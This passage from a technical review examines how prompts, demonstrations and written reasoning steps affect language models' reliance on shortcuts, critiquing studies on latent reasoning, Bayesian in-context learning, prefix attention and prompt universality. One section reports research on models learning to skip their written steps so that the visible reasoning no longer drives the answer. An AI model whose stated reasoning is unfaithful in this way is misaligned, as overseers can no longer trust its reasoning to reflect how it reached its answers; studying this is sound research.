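Most reasoning models write their steps in words, but researchers have also trained models to reason without words. In a method called COCONUT, the model uses its internal state as its next input instead of choosing a word. Training begins with written steps and gradually replaces them with these wordless ones.

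Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether such training encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and put a passage about the correct answer before each question without stating the answer. The trained model scored close to 100% when test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

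After the first round of training, when the model still reasoned in words, about 20% of its errors were the wrong answer favoured by the passage. From the second round, when silent steps began, nearly 100% were. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that silent reasoning encourages the shortcut. But the model had also seen the misleading data twice by then, and they trained no model on written reasoning for the same number of rounds, so more training on the same passages could have caused the rise.

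A second test has a similar problem, because both models it compared reasoned silently. When C was the correct option in 75% of the training questions, C made up about 70% of the model's wrong answers, compared with about 30% after balanced training. That difference shows the effect of the biased data, so the test can't tell us what silent reasoning contributed.

Zhang and colleagues trained some models to reason in written steps and others in silent ones, then swapped the steps between MMLU questions. Swapping the written steps lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping the silent steps left it at about 61%. The silent steps evidently had little influence on the answer. A prompt asking for careful reasoning can improve an answer only through steps that affect it, so it would probably do little for a model trained to reason silently in this way.

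## Why a prompt can select a rule but often cannot replace one

The same kind of prompt often helped one model but did little for another, seemingly because the models were trained differently. Some theorists explain this by treating the prompt as evidence about which task the user means. Others analyze what added text can change inside a network with fixed weights. Both approaches suggest that a prompt mostly selects among rules the weights already support, though neither proves this for the models people use.

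### Demonstrations as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict its next word well, a model has to infer this hidden pattern, which they call a concept, from the text so far. On their account, in-context learning is the same inference applied to demonstrations. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model can infer the pattern and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols,

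p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Demonstrations shift the weight towards the concepts that fit them.

With only two candidate rules, the calculation reduces to odds:

odds after = odds before × p(demonstrations | shortcut) / p(demonstrations | intended rule)

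Suppose the odds after pretraining are 9 to 1 in favour of a word-overlap shortcut over the intended rule. A demonstration where the two rules predict different labels, and the given label matches the intended rule, is evidence against the shortcut, but not conclusive evidence, because labels can be wrong. If a quarter of labels are wrong, the given label has a probability of 3/4 under the intended rule and 1/4 under the shortcut, so it favours the intended rule by 3 to 1.

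| Demonstrations in the prompt | Odds, shortcut to intended rule |
|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 |
| 16 on which the rules agree | 9 to 1 |
| 1 on which they disagree | 3 to 1 |
| 2 on which they disagree | 1 to 1 |
| 3 on which they disagree | 1 to 3 |

The 16 ambiguous demonstrations don't change the odds between the two rules, because both rules predict their labels equally well. This may be why GPT-3.5 did better on HANS with demonstrations from the shortcut sets than with random ones from MNLI. The GPT-3 models' strong feature preferences would correspond to very uneven starting odds.

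A rule that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the demonstrations are. Xie and colleagues assume that the intended concept is among those behind the pretraining data. Given that and some technical assumptions, they prove that predictions become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, provided that for every rival concept θ

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side measures how much the distribution of words in a demonstration differs between the intended concept θ* and the rival. The right side is the error caused by the prompt's unnatural layout. After a nationality, the prompt gives a new person's name, whereas a biography would give an occupation. If a shortcut predicts the demonstrations as well as the intended rule does, the left side is close to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

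To test the account, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents generated from hidden concepts. The networks learned in context and did better with more and longer demonstrations. Their accuracy also depended on the order of the demonstrations, and in some settings they did better with no demonstrations.

Order mattered for GPT-3 in the pronoun experiment. The odds calculation doesn't predict this, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Xie and colleagues' full model can allow for some order effects, because it treats a prompt as one continuous document.

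*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a more formal objection from other researchers. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecasts must have the martingale property, which means that its next forecast must, on average, equal its current one. If it gives the next toss of a coin a 60% chance of heads, its forecasts for the toss after that must also average 60% across the possible results, weighted by the chance it gives each one. The researchers found that language models violate this property, and argue that in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. The odds are probably best treated as a rough description of what demonstrations do, not as the network's actual calculation.

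Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use the Bayesian view to work out which tasks have an ideal prompt. They conclude from it that prompting has some fundamental limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

### Demonstrations with random labels

If demonstrations mainly identify a task, it may matter less than one would expect whether their labels are correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by replacing the labels with random ones, and accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the overall format mattered more. Even replacing the labels with random English words worked better than removing them.

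This fits the Bayesian account, since the inputs and label words may be enough to identify a familiar task. Random labels are as likely to favour one rule as another, so their effects roughly cancel over many demonstrations.

The result is compatible with models learning from labels. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, whereas the labels in the planted-cue experiments correlated with a word or sentence, and the models learned that correlation. A standard test also can't show which rule a model is using, since a model given random labels could keep using a shortcut as easily as the intended rule. If correct labels help little on familiar tasks, labels that contradict a shortcut may have little effect too. That would explain why text-davinci-002 kept judging reviews by sentiment when half of its demonstrations contradicted sentiment.

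### What a prefix changes in one attention layer

The Bayesian account does not explain how a network processes a prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analyse this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and derive their main limit on prompting from the formula for attention.

In an attention layer, each token has a score sⱼ for every token j that it can draw on. The layer turns the scores into shares that add up to 1,

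aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

and outputs the average o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector of information from token j. Now put a prefix token with score s₀ and vector v₀ in front of the content. Its score joins the sum in the denominator, so the share of each content token becomes

a′ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)) = (1 − λ)aⱼ

where λ is the share that goes to the prefix. Every content token loses the same proportion of its share, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. The new output is

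o′ = (1 − λ)o + λv₀

For a longer prefix, λ is the prefix's total share of attention, and v₀ is the weighted average of its vectors. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) splits attention with a prefix into the same two parts.

Suppose a layer gives 60% of its attention to words that the premise and hypothesis share, 20% to the word "not" and 20% to everything else. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves 30%, 10% and 10%. The shared words still get three times as much attention as "not", because a prefix can only scale all three shares down by the same factor and add something to the layer's output. Fine-tuning could reverse that ratio because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

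The derivation assumes that the content scores stay the same, which holds only in the first layer. By the second, each content token's vector includes some of λv₀, so the scores and the ratios can change, depending on what the fixed weights do with the added vector. Large models have dozens of layers, so the result for a single layer doesn't rule out a prompt that redirects attention from shared words to "not".

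Experiments support this reservation. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) examined prefix-tuning, which trains vectors that are placed before the content in the attention layers. The prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. The tuned models still performed badly, so the paper looks for a cause other than too little change in attention.

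There is also an exception within a single layer, because the ratios are fixed only for tokens that were already there, and an added token has its own scores. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) proves for a one-layer model that a trained prompt can attend to the few relevant tokens in its input. Most language models let a token draw only on earlier text, so an instruction would have to come after the question to work this way.

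### Prompts that can express any function

Most of this theory concerns soft prompts, which consist of freely chosen numbers. Every text prompt is equivalent to some soft prompt, but most soft prompts match no text. Any limit on what soft prompts can do therefore also applies to text prompts, but when a soft prompt succeeds at a task, there may be no text prompt that does the same.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, for a certain simple transformer, no soft prompt of any length can produce the right outputs for two particular training examples. Changing the weights of the layer after attention, however, can fit any two examples that are still distinct when they reach that layer.

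Later results are much more favourable to prompting. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov et al. (2024) prove that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the network doesn't even need training. With the right soft prompt, one attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones. Their prompt makes the layer imitate a classical estimator,

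f̂(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

which averages known values yᵢ and gives more weight to points xᵢ near x. Attention computes an average of the same form, with exp(sᵢ) in the role of K.

This is compatible with the derivation for one layer. A prefix can't rearrange attention within the content, but it can take nearly all the attention, and the content then determines which part of the prefix is used. The prompt works as a lookup table that holds the new rule. Writing such a table requires already knowing the right answers for a great many inputs, and a user who wants to avoid an unknown shortcut rarely knows them.

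Prompts made of words are more limited. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) noted that the power of prompting for discrete functions was still unexplored. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, have since proved several limits for real text:

- For some sets of questions, no transformer exists that text prompts of practical length can steer to every possible set of answers.
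- When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the average probability of its words.
- When the prompt is long enough, questions of equal length that end in the same token get nearly the same answer.
- Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

The results on length fit the attention formula. As an answer grows, the prompt's share λ shrinks, and as a prompt grows, λ approaches 1 and the question's share approaches zero. The theorems show that such lengths exist for each model, but not whether prompts used in practice come near them. Yu and colleagues point out that their limits don't contradict the universality results, which use soft prompts or specially built transformers. Other researchers have designed a transformer that can carry out any computable procedure its prompt describes. Whether a prompt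 can install a new rule therefore depends on whether the model's weights can run rules supplied as text.

Yu and colleagues also ask when a prompt that does well on a sample will do well on new items. Let N be the number of labelled items, L the longest prompt allowed and T the number of different tokens. With probability 1 − δ, the share of items solved in the sample differs from the share solved in general by at most

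(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

This holds for every prompt of up to L tokens at once, so it still applies when someone tries many prompts and keeps the best. With prompts of up to 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ at 5%, guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 points requires about 730,000 items. For a single prompt written before seeing the sample, a standard bound requires about 740. These are worst-case figures, and a real search would usually need far fewer items. Both guarantees assume that new items come from the same distribution as the sample, so neither applies when a cue stops working.

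### What written steps add

Writing out steps gives a model extra passes, which matter because each pass is limited. A model with 60 layers carries out only 60 rounds of attention and calculation per word, however hard the question is.

Suppose a question says which of several cups hides a ball, then lists swaps of the cups. The ball's position after the tenth swap depends on its position after the ninth. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, which reduces 100 swaps to 7 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, and the sequential computation grows with the length of the text it writes.

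A written result is also new content with its own attention scores. Later words can draw on it directly, and the fixed ratios in the one-layer derivation don't prevent this.

Extra computation helps most when the intended rule takes more steps than a model can carry out in a single pass. The model may then use a shortcut because it can't do anything better, and writing out the steps makes it possible to apply the intended rule. Other shortcuts have a different cause. Recognizing that "The lawyer was encouraged by the actor" implies "The actor encouraged the lawyer" takes few steps, so a model that gets such a pair wrong probably doesn't lack computation. This may be one reason step-by-step prompts have had mixed results on HANS.

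### Models that learn to skip a step

Written steps also leave the cue in the prompt, and the model may take its answer from there. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when this happens by training small transformers from scratch on two million arithmetic problems. Each problem had one written step, as in

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

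The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers changed the first number in the step to find out where an answer came from. If the step becomes 50 − 19, a model that relies on the step answers 31, and a model that skips it still answers 96.

In one run, they also put random errors in 1% of the original expressions and 10% of the written steps in the training data. The model first learned to use the step, which made it right about 90% of the time. For a while, it was then very uncertain whenever the expression and the step disagreed. Finally it skipped the step, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. It had learned to use the more reliable source, as it should in ordinary training, but its written step no longer had much influence on its answer.

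When the steps contained few errors, the models kept using them. They did so even when the training data contained no errors, though calculating from the original expression would have been just as accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference in training for simpler calculations, since the step leaves one operation to do and the original expression two. When they made the original expression harder, the steps had to contain more errors before the models began to skip them. This fits the trials of corrupted reasoning, in which two ordinary models copied more errors on the tests that were harder for them. By the same logic, a cue that gives the answer with less work than the written step should make models more likely to skip the step.

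Wang and colleagues tested that directly with problems such as (a − b) × c → d × c, modulo 38. They treat c values of 0, 2 and 19 as shortcuts because the answer is then often 0. Their main text and appendix describe one measure in opposite ways, but the appendix shows that changing d affected the answer less when c had one of these values. They conclude that the models skip steps more when a shortcut is available.

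The test doesn't establish this, because the arithmetic would produce the same pattern in a model that never skips a step. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. Replacing d with a random number leaves the correct result of the step unchanged about 52% of the time on average for the three special values of c, compared with about 8% over all values of c. The experiments with errors in the training data are better evidence that models can learn to skip steps, but they concern tiny models, and Wang and colleagues varied the training, not the prompt.

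### Training a model to use demonstrations differently

If a model learns in training how to respond to demonstrations, different training might make the same demonstrations less misleading. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this on the waterbird and landbird photographs, in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. They trained an 80-million-parameter transformer to label a picture, given a sequence of up to 512 labelled pictures, each encoded as a list of numbers.

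The usual method failed in two ways. First, the model ignored the demonstrations because the task never changed and it had memorised the task in its weights. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was essentially the same with 512 demonstrations as with two. Second, the model relied on the background, because the background was as good a cue for the final picture as for the others.

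Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the positions of the numbers differently in each sequence, so the model had to infer the encoding from the demonstrations. They also kept the background cue in the demonstrations but chose the pictures to be labelled so that the background no longer predicted the bird, and relying on it caused errors during training. The resulting model matched and sometimes outperformed standard methods, including one designed to protect the worst-performing group.

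The model could learn new tasks from demonstrations if the tasks contained no misleading cue, but it failed on those that contained one. Training on many artificial tasks with different cues fixed this for new tasks generated in a similar way. On other tasks, success depended on how strong the misleading cue was. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar limits. In that work, transformers trained on too few regression tasks behaved like Bayesian estimators with those tasks as their prior, and did poorly on new ones.

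This evidence is about training, and the data were pictures. But it shows that a model doesn't have to use a cue in its demonstrations if it has learned from examples in which such cues fail. The method also needed a background label for every training picture, so somebody had to know the cue in advance.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

When a prompt tells a model to ignore a cue, accuracy can rise for reasons other than the model understanding the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2022) showed that models can do well even with irrelevant or misleading prompts. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) went further and searched for irrelevant prompts that work well.

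Qwen3.5-27B wrote prompts styled as rituals, secret briefings or night-watch notes, and a filter rejected any that contained task-related words. The researchers scored the prompts on labelled questions, had the model write variations on the best ones and repeated this for three rounds. They compared the winners with seven general prompts, such as a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, a program that optimises prompts for a particular task. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and other subjects.

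| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant, one per benchmark | Irrelevant, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the best general prompt for the two small models, but much better for the two larger ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, they also beat the prompts optimised for the task.

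The prompts were still partly relevant to the task, because the researchers required each one to tell the model to answer the question directly and to end with the answer in a set format. These instructions may account for much of the gain. With the general prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47% to 83% on GSM8K, less than the much smaller Gemma 2 9B had scored on a sample of it in 2024. The newer model is very unlikely to be that bad at school arithmetic, so the scoring program may have failed to read many of its answers.

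The transfer tests also suggest that format matters. Prompts found for OLMo 3 on medical multiple-choice questions lowered its GSM8K score from 89.7% to 14.2%, probably because they specified a letter answer, while GSM8K requires a number. Format isn't the whole explanation, though, because the smallest model scored close to chance on a set of murder mysteries when the prompt contained only the format rule, and scored highest when the prompt also included all the other parts.

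Batorski and colleagues then replaced most of each prompt with gibberish, keeping only a little plain English about answering and format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best general prompt. The higher scores evidently didn't depend on the rituals and secret briefings in the readable prompts.

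Meaning did matter when the aim was to make the model always choose option A. With Qwen3.5-27B, readable prompts achieved this 99.7% of the time and gibberish prompts 56.7%. The instructions for writing the readable prompts suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", which hint at the first option without naming it, so the model seems to have responded to what the words meant.

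If a prompt that warns a model about a cue improves its performance, that alone doesn't show that the model has stopped using the cue. The prompt may also have changed the length of the answers, their format or the model's preferred label. A fair control prompt would have the same layout and answer rule, and be chosen with as much trial and error, but wouldn't mention the cue. Only a gain over that control, on items where the cue points to the wrong answer, would be good evidence that the warning worked.
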